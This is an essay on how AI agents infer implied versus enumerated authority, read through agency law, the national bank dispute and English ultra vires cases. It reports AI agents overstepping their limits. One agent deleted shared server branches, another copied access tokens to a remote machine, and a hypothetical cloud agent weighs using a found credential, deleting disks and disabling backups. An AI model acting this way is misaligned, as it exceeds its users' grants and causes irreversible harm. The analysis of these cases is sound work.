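# Implied and Enumerated Authority in Delegating Open-Ended Goals to AI Agents

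## What an agent may do and what it can do

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using tools. It can run commands, edit files, search the web and send messages, and it chooses most of those steps itself. The person who sets the goal almost never lists every step the agent may take, so the agent has to work out which unlisted steps that person would permit. Company directors, trustees, employees and public officials also act under powers that someone else wrote down incompletely, and courts have long had to decide what such powers include. Broadly, a person can give authority either by listing the permitted actions or by stating the purpose and leaving the means open.

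A case in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how the inference can go wrong. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and the company adapted the case from its own incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work inside a software project. Programmers keep branches on their own machines and also on a shared server, where colleagues can see them. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Git-Mastery's *Deleting Branches from a Remote* explains that deleting a branch from the server leaves the local copy in place, but colleagues no longer see it.

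Nobody had tampered with the agent's instructions, and Anthropic does not think it had a goal of its own. Its task was to clean up branches, which involves deleting them.

In this case, the agent acted as though having a goal and the access to pursue it gave it the authority to do so. The user's goal was a tidier set of branches. The agent's authority was whatever the user had agreed to let it do towards that goal, which surely included deleting some branches, though it is unclear which ones and where. Its access was whatever its tools and logins made technically possible, which included deleting branches on the server.

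An agent may be able to take an action that it isn't authorised to take. Anthropic now has a second model, a classifier, review the agent's riskier actions before they run. The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is a narrower question than whether the action relates to the user's goal. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of research on agents' permissions, similarly distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from what it is authorised to do. They add that an agent can often reach the same goal in several ways, and that permission for one does not necessarily cover another. For example, an assistant preparing a report from a firm's records can process them locally or send them to an outside service. Both methods produce the report, but only the second gives the records to another company, so a finished report doesn't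 prove that the agent stayed within its authority.

An agent's access can exceed its authority or fall short of it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can send a valid request to a broker, although its authority excludes placing orders. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) test the opposite case. A user asks a coding agent to publish its work, but the server rejects the agent's own credential (a password, key or token that proves identity to a computer system). The agent is authorised to publish but lacks the access. A colleague's valid credential in a nearby file would provide it, but nobody has told the agent that it may act under the colleague's name.

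Access is sometimes a sign of authority, since somebody granted it, but people also grant broad access for reasons that have little to do with the task. Anthropic's engineers note that many Claude Code users who otherwise approved actions by hand had set up blanket rules for convenience, such as one allowing any command. Approving actions by hand is now less common. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that review by the classifier became Claude Code's default setting in August 2026.

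### Principal, grant and authority

Legal terms fit this situation closely enough to be useful. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from a standard summary of American common law, defines agency as the relationship that arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent then has a duty to act only within its authority.

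An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses agency law to analyse such systems, but points out that the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs, "at present", as instruments of the people who use them. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) add two practical differences. A human agent consents to the role, and can owe money or face prosecution for misbehaving in it. Neither is true of software, so applying the law's distinctions to AI agents does not bring with it the penalties that give people a reason to respect those distinctions.

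A grant is everything the principal has said or done that gives the agent authority. It includes the instruction, the settings, any standing rules for the project, and the context of the request. Zhou and Zhang use the word more narrowly, for a user's act of delegating part of their own authority under stated conditions. In their version, the delegation must also stay within the policy of the user's organisation.

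Enumerated authority is authority that the principal gives by listing the permitted actions, tools or resources. Implied authority covers unlisted actions, and the agent infers it from the stated goal, the listed powers or the circumstances. Riedl and Desai illustrate the two with an errand. Someone tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail, to spend up to $100 and to make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. The principal has named the service and the limits and has left out the carrier, so the choice of carrier falls under implied authority. If UPS costs $95 and the Postal Service $75, an agent who picks UPS because the post has been unreliable has probably acted within its authority. An agent who spends $150 has probably not, and may have to pay the extra $50. (The law's test for unlisted actions turns on what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted.)

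*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes implicit delegation, where a system infers authority from an instruction or the surrounding session, from explicit delegation, which produces a concrete object such as a token or a written policy. This distinction only partly matches the one between implied and enumerated authority. For example, if a user lists permitted actions in an ordinary sentence, the authority is enumerated, but no machine is enforcing it yet.

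An agent overreaches when it acts outside its grant in pursuit of the principal's own goal. Many researchers call this "overeager" behaviour. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally. Let A be the set of actions that a prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action is overeager when it lies outside A and either changes something or reads from a fixed list of sensitive locations, such as the folder that holds a user's login keys. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. The set A includes deleting two junk files, but not deleting an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

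The definition is exact about everything except A. Qu and colleagues can specify A because they design the scenarios. A user with a real folder has not specified A, so the agent must guess what A contains.

### How an AI agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. A layer of ordinary software around it, often called a harness, turns it into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which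 may take hundreds of rounds for a single request. When a tool needs to reach a protected system, it presents a credential. The system can check that the credential is valid, but it cannot tell from this alone whether the principal wanted this particular action.

The resulting access can be very wide. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that the agent can run any command its user could run. Restrictions may also cover only some tools. The Codex sandbox, which limits the files and networks that commands can reach, applies to the built-in command tool, but tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

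The model receives its grant of authority largely as text in the prompt, which has a maximum length. When a long session approaches that limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If a user wrote "leave the server alone" in the first message, that instruction could drop out of the prompt before the work is finished. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a separate project file.

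Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo its edits, but it cannot do this for databases, deployments or other remote systems. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list reversibility among the features that should shape a delegation. They argue that tasks with irreversible effects, such as deleting a database or sending an external email, call for tighter control than drafting the email does. In their account, delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work.

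### What a list leaves out and a goal lets in

Because an agent chooses its steps as it works through the loop, the plan does not yet exist when the goal is delegated, and a list of permitted actions written then will be incomplete. Claude Code, told to fix some failing tests, might run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. Nobody may know which file needs editing until the error appears. Zhou and Zhang count this among the basic difficulties of controlling agents, because the initial grant of authority has to leave room for discovery and still limit what follows. Riedl and Desai consider it impractical, if not impossible, to list all acceptable behaviours, or all constraints, for a complex system in a complex setting.

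Lists of dangerous things have the same problem. Anthropic's engineers listed the permission rules that auto mode should suspend because they would let the agent run arbitrary code, but conceded that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". A principal can make a list of permitted actions cover more by broadening its entries, but an entry such as "run any command" permits almost everything the machine can do and leaves the principal with little of the control the list was supposed to provide.

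Principals also leave gaps in their instructions on purpose. Deborah DeMott, a scholar of agency law on whom Kolt draws, observes that a principal may expect the agent's training to make it better able to decide when the time comes. Anthropic gives its users similar advice under the heading "Delegate, don't dictate", telling them they don't need to specify which files to read or which commands to run. A user who follows this advice gives the agent mostly implied authority.

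A goal has the opposite fault, because it excludes actions that don't contribute to the result but allows nearly all others. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The user has not specified the platform, the kinds of transaction, the customers or the marketing methods. Kolt also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that people tend to leave something they care about out of an objective, and the system then tends to find a solution that pushes the omitted thing to an extreme.

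Each step towards such a result can look sensible given the step before. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's report that its model GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job. The user had asked it only to keep the job alive. Copying the tokens helped to restart the job, and restarting it helped to keep it alive, so the goal alone did not indicate where to stop.

Even a strict rule that treats silence as refusal depends on someone having decided in advance that some unrequested actions are acceptable. Anthropic comes close to such a rule with its classifier, which is instructed to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Applied to every action, that rule would stop an agent from opening a file the user had not named. Anthropic avoids this by letting the agent read files, and edit files inside the project, without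 consulting the classifier.

### The cloud bill

A firm rents computers and storage from a cloud provider, and its usage-based monthly bill has reached $50,000. Someone at the firm tells an AI agent to cut the bill to $40,000 and gives it administrator access to the account, which lets it create, change or delete almost anything there. The firm has not listed the permitted actions or said how to make the savings. The agent could meet the target by switching off every machine, but nobody at the firm would want that.

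The agent looks through the account and finds five things it could do:

- **Shrink an idle machine.** One rented server has done almost no work for weeks. A smaller size costs less, and an administrator can change the size back.
- **Delete another team's unattached disks.** These are storage volumes that no machine is using at present. The provider charges for them all the same, and they may still hold data.
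- **Sign a three-year, $300,000 spending commitment.** The provider offers lower prices to customers who promise to spend a fixed amount. The promise comes to about $8,333 a month for 36 months.
- **Use a credential found in a configuration file.** The credential opens a second account, which the agent's own login does not. Machines in that account appear on the same bill.
- **Switch off backups.** The provider charges for storing copies of the firm's data. Without new copies the firm's services would run as before, until someone needed to restore something.

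## Choosing between a list of powers and a stated purpose

The firm in the cloud example gave its agent a purpose and a monthly bill of $40,000, but no list of permitted actions. It could instead have written a list, which looks safer. For example, the list could have allowed the agent only to shrink machines that had been idle for a month and delete test files older than ninety days. But US constitutional law and English company law both began with similar lists, and judges in both had to deal with actions that a list left out but its purposes seemed to call for.

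### The dispute over the national bank

The US Constitution lists the powers of Congress, including the powers to tax, borrow money, regulate commerce between the states, raise armies and establish post offices. The last entry lets Congress make all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its powers. No entry mentions a bank, so when Congress passed a bill to create the national bank that Treasury Secretary Alexander Hamilton had proposed, President Washington asked his cabinet whether the Constitution allowed it.

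In his *Opinion on the Constitutionality of the Bill for Establishing a National Bank* (1791), Secretary of State Thomas Jefferson argued that none of the powers listed in the Constitution allowed Congress to create the bank. The bill laid no tax and borrowed no money. It didn't regulate commerce either, because creating a bank, like growing a bushel of wheat, only produces something people can buy and sell. The last entry on the list let Congress make laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers, but Jefferson read "necessary" to cover only means without which a listed power would be "nugatory", or worthless. A bank might make it more convenient to move tax money around the country, but treasury orders and the existing banks could already do most of that. If convenience were enough, he warned, Congress could do anything, because an ingenious person can connect almost any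 measure to some item on a long list.

The Constitution lets Congress lay taxes to provide for the general welfare. Jefferson also wrote that laying taxes is the power, and the general welfare is the purpose for which Congress may use it. Reading the purpose as a separate power, he argued, would reduce the whole document to one phrase that lets Congress do whatever it considers good. An instruction to an agent is easy to misread in the same way. "Shrink idle machines to reduce the bill" authorizes the agent to shrink idle machines, but not to reduce the bill by other means.

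In his reply to Jefferson, printed with Jefferson's text in *Opinions on the Constitutionality of a National Bank* (1791), Hamilton argued that people in ordinary speech call a thing necessary when they mean that it is useful or helpful. He thought Jefferson was reading the word as though "absolutely" stood in front of it, and that few government measures would pass such a strict test. Congress had already provided for lighthouses under its power to regulate trade, although it could have regulated trade without them. Hamilton held that the degree of necessity was a matter of opinion and bore on whether a measure was wise, while Congress's right to adopt it depended on how the means related to the end.

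Hamilton asked whether the end fell within a listed power, whether the measure had an obvious relation to that end, and whether anything in the Constitution forbade it. Under this test, Congress still could not create a corporation to run the police of Philadelphia, because it had no authority over policing there. Hamilton added that in close cases, a weaker connection to a listed end is enough if the measure takes away no existing right of a state or a person. This criterion would separate two of the cloud agent's options, since shrinking an idle machine probably takes nothing from anyone, while deleting another team's disks may destroy something that belongs to them.

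Washington accepted Hamilton's argument and signed the bill, as *Implied Powers of the U.S. Constitution* (2006), an encyclopaedia article, recounts.

### Marshall's test

Congress let the first bank's charter lapse in 1811 and created a second bank in 1816. Maryland then taxed the bank's notes. According to Teaching American History's introduction to *McCulloch v. Maryland*, a cashier named James McCulloch refused to pay, and the state sued him for a $110 penalty. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall held for a unanimous Supreme Court that Congress had the power to create the bank.

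Marshall agreed with Hamilton about the word "necessary" and found better evidence in the text. Another part of the Constitution forbids states to tax imports except where "absolutely necessary" for their inspection laws, so the drafters knew how to write the stricter standard when they wanted it. He also showed that the strict reading would exclude powers that everyone accepted. Read literally, Congress's power to establish post offices and post roads ends once it has established them. But people had inferred from it a power to carry the mail between post offices, and from that a power to punish people who rob the mail, though neither is indispensable to the existence of a post office.

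His deeper reason was that nobody can list all the means in advance. The drafters meant the Constitution to last for ages and could foresee future emergencies only dimly, if at all. Fixing every means beforehand would have been an unwise attempt to provide for those emergencies "by immutable rules".

Marshall's test first requires a legitimate end within the scope of the Constitution, which ties an implied power back to the grant. The means must then be appropriate and plainly adapted to that end, which requires a real connection but not the best or only means. The means must also not be prohibited and must fit the letter and spirit of the Constitution, so a useful measure still fails if another provision forbids it. In a separate passage, Marshall added that the Court would strike down a law that Congress passed "under the pretext" of using its powers while pursuing an object not entrusted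 to it, so even a useful measure can fail because of its aim.

A principal who applied this test to the cloud agent would probably dislike the result. The agent's end is a lower bill, which the firm asked for. Switching off backups is plainly adapted to that end because it lowers the bill at once. Nothing in the instruction prohibits it, and there is no pretext, since the agent is trying to save money. Only the "spirit" of the grant could rule it out, and Marshall said little about how to determine that.

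Marshall refused to weigh how badly Congress needed the bank because he considered that a question for the legislature. Even Jefferson ended by advising Washington to defer to Congress if the arguments on each side seemed evenly balanced. Both men were giving an elected body the benefit of the doubt, and they could not simply ask the Constitution's makers what they meant. An AI agent answers to no voters, and it usually has a principal who can answer a question the same day. The parts of Marshall's test are useful for organising an argument about an unlisted action, but these differences leave much less reason to copy his deference.

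### Whether a list can still limit anything

James Madison had come to accept the bank by 1819, but according to Teaching American History, he complained that Marshall's reasoning left no "practical limit" on what Congress could do. Schwartz (2021), in *McCulloch v. Maryland and the Incoherence of Enumerationism*, turns this complaint into a general argument about enumerationism, his name for the belief that the Constitution limits the national government by listing its powers.

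Schwartz distinguishes implied powers from instances of a listed power. Opening a post office in a particular town is an instance of the listed power to establish post offices. Making mail theft a crime is an implied power, because it helps the post office work but doesn't establish one. An implied power therefore always lies outside the definition of the listed power it serves. Yet hardly any listed power can work without implied ones, since a post office needs a building and staff, and a tax needs people to collect it. A government "limited to" its listed powers therefore also has unlisted powers to carry them out, and Schwartz thinks this exception is broad enough to defeat the rule. He doubts that even adding the word "expressly" to the Constitution would have excluded implied powers. By the same reasoning, an agent told to "do only what I have listed" still has to choose some unlisted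 steps.

Jefferson meant his strict test to contain the problem, but Schwartz argues that it defeats itself. Most ends have more than one means. If Congress can raise money by taxing imports or by taxing whiskey, then neither tax is strictly necessary, and the test forbids both. It would likewise forbid the cloud agent from shrinking any machine, since the agent can always shrink another one instead. Schwartz thinks other tests work little better. If Congress may use only the best means, every dispute about policy becomes a dispute about power, because people disagree about what is best. If it may use only the ordinary means, as Attorney General Edmund Randolph advised Washington, it can hardly do anything new.

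Schwartz argues that *expressio unius*, a rule lawyers often fall back on, also fails because the Constitution's entries differ so much in breadth. Under this rule, naming some items implies that the rest are excluded. The Constitution names counterfeiting, piracy and treason as crimes that Congress may punish. If naming those three excluded all others, Congress could not punish tax evasion or mail theft, and almost nobody believes that.

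The main reply is that readers do take lists as limits, and are often right to. *The Sum of All Delegated Power* (Lash, 2014) answers the constitutional scholar Richard Primus, who had pointed out that a list can cover everything available, as when a shop has three flavours of ice cream and offers all three. Lash accepts the logic but says that context usually decides whether a list is a limit. His example is a woman who tells a man that he and a friend may eat the leftover casserole, the broccoli and the cheese squares. She hasn't said that the rest of the fridge is off limits, but he will understand that it is. Lash argues that the Constitution's first readers understood its list of powers in the same way, because existing states with general powers were handing over only some of them.

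Primus has since developed his view in a book. According to Michigan Law's summary, he argues that a list of powers serves mainly to make sure the listed powers are included, and that the limits on Congress come from elsewhere. In *Constitutional Anti-Enumerationism from William Winslow Crosskey to Richard Primus*, Baude (2025) doubts that those other limits would be enough on their own, because judges and politicians protect the states partly out of a belief that federal power is limited, and might stop if they gave up that belief.

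Lash is surely right about the fridge, but his example limits what the two people may eat and leaves open how they go about it. They may presumably use the plates and the oven, but the list doesn't make clear whether they may put the last of the butter on the broccoli. So a list with implied powers mostly limits ends, and a principal who wants to limit means has to add prohibitions.

How much a list of powers limits an agent also depends on how narrow its entries are. At a workshop on Schwartz's paper, one participant offered the counterexample of a babysitter told to put a child to bed at eight. Schwartz replied that the babysitter still chooses between a story and warm milk, but conceded that such a detailed instruction leaves comparatively little choice of means. Most delegations to AI agents are closer to the babysitter's instruction than to Congress's power to "regulate commerce," which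 can justify almost any action. An instruction to "restart the test server if it stops responding" can justify very few.

### How companies outgrew their lists

English lawyers faced the same problem repeatedly, because from the mid-nineteenth century a company's founders had to register a statement of its objects, meaning the business it existed to carry on. Shareholders and lenders could learn from the statement what the company might do with their money.

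The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company was registered to make and sell railway carriages and to do business as mechanical engineers and general contractors. Its directors then agreed to finance the building of a railway in Belgium. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this was ultra vires, or beyond the company's powers, and that the contract was therefore void. The judges interpreted "general contractors" by the words beside it, so that it covered only contracts connected with mechanical engineering. They also held that the shareholders could not have ratified the contract afterwards, even unanimously.

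A list of powers read that strictly would have restricted companies in the way Marshall feared for Congress. Five years later the same court loosened the rule in *Attorney General v Great Eastern Railway* (1880), which concerned a railway company that had agreed to hire out locomotives and carriages to another line. Lord Selborne took a position close to that in *McCulloch*. He said that courts should apply the doctrine reasonably and allow whatever they could fairly regard as incidental to the authorised business, unless the legislature had expressly prohibited it.

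Company lawyers did not want a contract's validity to depend on whether a judge would later find it incidental to the company's stated objects, so they wrote longer lists. By the time of *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), a company set up to run rubber and tobacco estates had about thirty clauses of objects, including dealing in shares, and a final clause stating that each was a separate object not limited by the others. The company had underwritten shares in an oil company. The House of Lords felt obliged to hold that it had the power to do so, though the judges complained that such wordy drafting hid the company's real business.

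The next step was to let the directors decide what the company could do. In *Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966), a housebuilder had charged a fee for introducing another firm to a source of finance, and the other firm refused to pay, saying that the housebuilder had no power to act as a broker. One clause in the housebuilder's list of powers allowed any other business that the directors thought they could advantageously carry on alongside the main one. The Court of Appeal held that the directors' honest opinion was enough. An outsider could learn almost nothing from such a list, because its scope depended on the views of the people it was supposed to restrain. Users of coding agents similarly tend to broaden their allow-rules each time a narrow one blocks the agent.

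Parliament eventually changed the default so that, under the Companies Act 2006, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles (its internal rules) specifically restrict them. The Act also protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith, so a restriction now binds the directors but not those outsiders. Directors must still use their powers only for the purposes for which those powers were given.

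The proper-purpose rule can forbid an action that a list of powers would allow. In *Howard Smith v Ampol Petroleum* (1974), two shareholders held a majority of a company, but the directors favoured a rival bidder. The directors had the power to issue new shares, and the company did need money. They issued enough shares to the rival to turn the majority into a minority. On appeal from Australia, the Privy Council set the issue aside because the directors' main purpose had been to shift control of the company. In *Eclairs Group v JKX Oil & Gas* (2015), directors had the power to suspend the votes of shareholders who failed to answer questions about who owned their shares. The UK Supreme Court held that they could use this power to get answers but not to win a vote at the annual meeting. Lord Sumption distinguished exceeding a power from abusing it, which means acting within its wording but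 for the wrong reason.

An AI agent can abuse a power in this sense while obeying its list. Suppose a firm lets its agent restart machines to install updates, and the agent restarts a colleague's machine to free up capacity for its own job. A permission check that looks only at the command will allow the restart. But purpose is harder to establish for software than for directors. A court can draw on minutes, letters and cross-examination, while the principal has a log of the agent's steps and the model's written reasoning, which may not be what produced the action.

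### The council that inferred a power to trade swaps

Directors got wide powers, but English local councils long remained under the older rule. In the House of Lords case *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council* (1991), Lord Templeman said that a council may do only what Parliament has expressly or impliedly authorised. Section 111 of the Local Government Act 1972 gives councils a general entry much like the American one, covering anything that facilitates their functions or is "conducive or incidental to" them. A published summary of *Hazell* traces the wording to the principles of the *Great Eastern Railway* case.

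Hammersmith and Fulham, a London council, began trading interest-rate swaps in 1983, and *Thirty years of ultra vires* (2018) counts nearly 600 derivatives transactions between 1987 and 1989 alone. In a simple swap, two parties agree on a notional sum that neither of them lends. One pays a fixed rate of interest on it and the other pays the market rate. If the sum is £10 million and a bank pays the council a fixed 10 per cent, the council gains £200,000 in a year when the market rate is 8 per cent and loses £300,000 when it is 13 per cent. The notional sums in the council's swaps came to about £6 billion, some fifteen times the £390 million it had lawfully borrowed by March 1989.

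The argument for a power to enter into swaps was that the council could borrow, borrowing means paying interest, and profits from swaps could help to pay that interest, so swaps were incidental to borrowing. Each step is plausible on its own, but Lord Templeman pointed out that the council was free to spend the profits on something else, and that the swaps had not enabled it to borrow or to choose between fixed and variable rates. The council had bet on interest rates and began to lose heavily when they rose.

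The courts disagreed about how far the general entry went. The Divisional Court in *Hazell* (1990) held all the swaps unlawful, reasoning that section 111 supports functions found elsewhere in the Act and does not create new ones. The Court of Appeal thought some of the later swaps might be lawful if the council had used them to manage the interest on its existing debt. The House of Lords held them all unlawful, partly because, according to Maitland Chambers' summary of *Hazell* (1991), a schedule to the Act set out a detailed scheme for council borrowing, and an incidental power to swap was inconsistent with it. Where a principal has regulated a subject in detail, an agent has less room to infer further powers over it.

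The ruling also affected people who had not been reckless. The Bank of England's *Local authority swaps* (1991) reports that some 130 authorities had dealt with about 80 banks, and that nobody had voiced doubts about the authorities' powers until 1987, some five years after the trade began. Banks had asked for assurances and received them. In a later case, *Guinness Mahon v Kensington and Chelsea* (published by BAILII), a swap had run its full five years and left the council £384,409 ahead. Years of common practice had not given councils the power to make swaps, so the contract had been void from the start and the bank could recover the money.

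The Lords were equally strict about chains of inference. Richmond council had charged developers for advice given before they applied for planning permission. Local Government Lawyer, a trade publication, explains the reasoning: the advice was incidental to planning, but the charge was only incidental to the advice, so section 111 did not authorise it. Estates Gazette adds that the Lords required the power to charge to be necessarily implied, even if the charge was reasonable. Marshall had approved such a chain, from post offices to carrying mail to punishing mail robbers. The stricter English approach seems the better starting point for AI agents, because a series of short, plausible steps led an agent asked to keep a job running to copy access tokens to a remote machine.

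The Localism Act 2011 has since given councils a much broader power, to do anything an individual generally may do. In *Interest rate swaps*, the finance lawyers Waller and Dorling discuss a swap that Plymouth City Council used to fix the interest on its variable-rate debt. They think the new power arguably covers this, provided the council is reducing its risk. Yet banks remain reluctant to rely on it. Their lawyers usually insist on an express power to trade swaps, even from ordinary companies, whose objects are unrestricted by law. A broad grant may satisfy the principal and the agent but leave a third party unwilling to deal with the agent until it sees the specific power in writing.

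### When a list is worth writing

Judges came to these questions after someone had chosen the form of the grant. Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, examined the choice itself in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). In his terms, a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves some of that to whoever judges the act afterwards. An entry on a list of permitted actions works like a rule, and a purpose-based grant works like a standard.

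In Kaplow's comparison, a rule takes more effort to write than a standard, because somebody has to investigate the cases in advance. It takes less effort to use, because under a standard each person has to predict what it allows and each judge has to decide what it meant. The writer of a rule does the extra work once, while the users of a standard do theirs every time. A rule therefore tends to take less total effort when the same situation comes up often, and a standard when situations are rare and differ from one another. Kaplow also warns against assuming that rules must be crude, since a rule can be as detailed as its writer likes, though more detail takes more effort to write.

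Let F be the extra cost of writing the rule, r the cost of each case under the rule, s the cost of each case judged individually, and n the number of cases. The rule is cheaper when F + nr < ns, or n > F/(s − r). Both r and s should include the average cost of mistakes.

Suppose the firm with the cloud bill has two jobs to delegate (the figures are invented). It has to stop test machines left running overnight about 400 times a year, and the cases are nearly identical. It also has to retire old systems about four times a year, and each system has its own data, users and connections.

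| | Stopping test machines | Retiring old systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 400 | 4 |
| Writing the rule | 300 | 1,200 |
| Each case under the rule | 0.5 | 15 |
| Each case judged by staff | 3 | 60 |
| First-year cost with the rule | 500 | 1,260 |
| First-year cost case by case | 1,200 | 240 |
| Cases needed before the rule is cheaper | more than 120 | more than 26 |

The firm should write a rule for the test machines, and it will recover the effort within four months. A rule for retiring systems would not save effort overall until the twenty-seventh case, nearly seven years away, and by then the systems it describes will probably be gone.

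The table assumes that a member of staff judges each case. Letting the agent judge saves most of that time but adds time spent repairing its mistakes. If the agent wrongly stops a test machine once in 200 cases and each mistake takes four hours to repair, the average is 1.2 minutes a case. The rule then needs about 430 cases to break even instead of 120, so a capable agent makes a stated purpose more attractive even for routine work. For retiring systems, letting the agent judge takes more time than asking a person. If the agent gets one in ten cases wrong and each mistake takes 100 hours to repair, the average is 600 minutes a case, ten times as long as asking a person.

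So a rare and varied task calls for judgement, but the agent isn't necessarily the one who should exercise it. Courts mostly decide what Kaplow's standards mean after the act, when they can order the loser to pay. But a court cannot restore a firm's only copy of some data once it is lost. When an action is hard to undo, the principal has to judge it before the agent takes it.

The number of cases a rule covers also depends on who writes it. A single user may ask an agent to clean up branches only twice a year, and would waste an afternoon writing rules for it. The agent's supplier sees the same request from a great many users, so even weeks spent on a rule about deleting shared branches amount to very little work per case. The supplier or the user's organisation should therefore write the rules about common actions, and the individual user can usually just state a purpose.

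The firm can use different forms for different parts of the cloud bill. Idle machines come up every week and look much alike, so a rule with a threshold is worth writing. A three-year spending commitment may come up only once in three years, so a detailed rule about which commitments are good is not worth the effort, but the firm can quickly write that the agent must ask before signing one.

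## Judging whether an unlisted action is authorised

However the firm writes its grant, the agent will have to consider actions that the grant doesn't mention. Constitutional and company law deal with this problem for bodies that may outlive everyone who set them up. Agency law deals with it in a more ordinary situation, where one person gives another a job and expects some common sense. Agency law best fits the cloud bill example, because someone at the firm gave the instruction and can still explain what they meant.

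The main American rule is section 2.02 of the Restatement of Agency, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free teaching text, reprints in full. An agent has authority for whatever the principal's words and conduct designate or imply. It also has authority for "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want when it decides how to act. Someone judging an unlisted action can turn this into a series of questions:

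1. What has the principal said or done that bears on the action? A clear permission or prohibition usually settles the matter.
2. What is the principal trying to achieve, and is the action necessary or incidental to it?
3. Would a reasonable person in the agent's position, knowing what the agent knows, think the principal wanted this done?
4. Is that still true at the moment of acting?
5. If the answer is still unclear, can the agent ask?

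### What the questions mean

The Restatement calls the material in the first question "manifestations", which include conduct as well as words. Kolt quotes an official comment under which an agent may have to work out its authority from what the principal says, from how the principal behaves, or from the position the principal has put it in. Giving an agent a login is conduct of this kind, as is giving it a login to one account but not another.

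"Necessary or incidental" is a much easier standard to meet than Jefferson's, because an act can qualify without being indispensable. In Open Casebook's example, a driver who takes a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, even though nobody mentioned petrol. A mechanic who agrees to repair brakes doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket. But the repair job does not authorise the mechanic to open a laboratory and develop new braking technology, which is a far bigger job than the repair, even though it might well lead to better brakes. An incidental act must be a subordinate part of the job that the principal handed over, as well as contribute to the goal.

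Section 2.02 also ranks the evidence for what is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs, however odd it is. For example, if a firm's engineers say "retire" when they mean "move to cheap storage", and the agent has read the page that explains this, an instruction to retire a database does not authorise the agent to delete it. If the agent knows of no special meaning, any meaning the principal kept private does not count, and the agent has to read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, the circumstances it has notice of and its duty to act for the principal's benefit.

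An agent can therefore be authorised to do something its principal did not want. If a reasonable programmer would have taken "clean up old branches" to include branches on the shared server, then the agent in Anthropic's example acted within its authority, and the user should have been clearer. More likely, a reasonable programmer would have remembered that colleagues use the branches on the server and asked which ones the user meant.

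An action's outcome doesn't determine whether it was authorised, because the American Law Institute ties authority to what the agent reasonably believes when it acts. An agent that deletes a disk on a guess has no authority to do so, even if the disk turns out to be empty, while a sensible change is authorised even if it causes an unforeseeable fault. Because authority depends on the agent's belief when it acts, careful drafting cannot remove the need for judgement. According to another comment that Kolt quotes, the agent still has to decide what to do when the time comes, even if the wording leaves no real doubt.

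The fifth question goes beyond the text of section 2.02. Kolt, drawing on the work of Deborah DeMott, writes that an agent must sometimes ask for clarification, though each question takes the principal's time and so reduces the benefit of delegating. An AI agent can send its question in seconds and work on other parts of the job while it waits, so it has less excuse for guessing than a ship's captain in 1800, who might have needed months to reach the owner.

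### What counts as evidence

The principal's own words are the first evidence to consider, and they often support more than one inference. The agent can infer from the firm's $40,000 target both what to aim for and when to stop. Once the bill is down to $40,000, the agent has little basis for thinking the firm wants further cuts.

Custom fills in what people in a trade leave unsaid. A US appeals court has described implied authority as covering the ancillary arrangements that are normal for carrying out a task, so anyone relying on custom has to show that the arrangement is normal.

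Past dealings are evidence of authority too. If the firm has watched its agent shrink ten idle test machines without objecting, the agent can reasonably infer that it may shrink an eleventh. The firm's silence is little evidence about machines that serve customers, because the firm has had no occasion to object to shrinking those.

Under the Restatement, authority also ends when events should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. Suppose the firm tells the agent on Monday to shrink idle machines, then on Tuesday signs a large customer whose traffic will need every machine the firm has. The agent is no longer authorised to shrink them, even if nobody has withdrawn the instruction.

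This part of the test depends on what the agent knows or should know. An AI agent can read the label on every machine in an account within minutes, so it is fair to expect it to have read them. But it would miss a remark over lunch that the finance team needs a certain server every January. It may also lose an early instruction when its software summarises a long conversation. An employee who forgets an instruction still has to follow it, and it would be strange to treat an AI agent more leniently because its software dropped the text.

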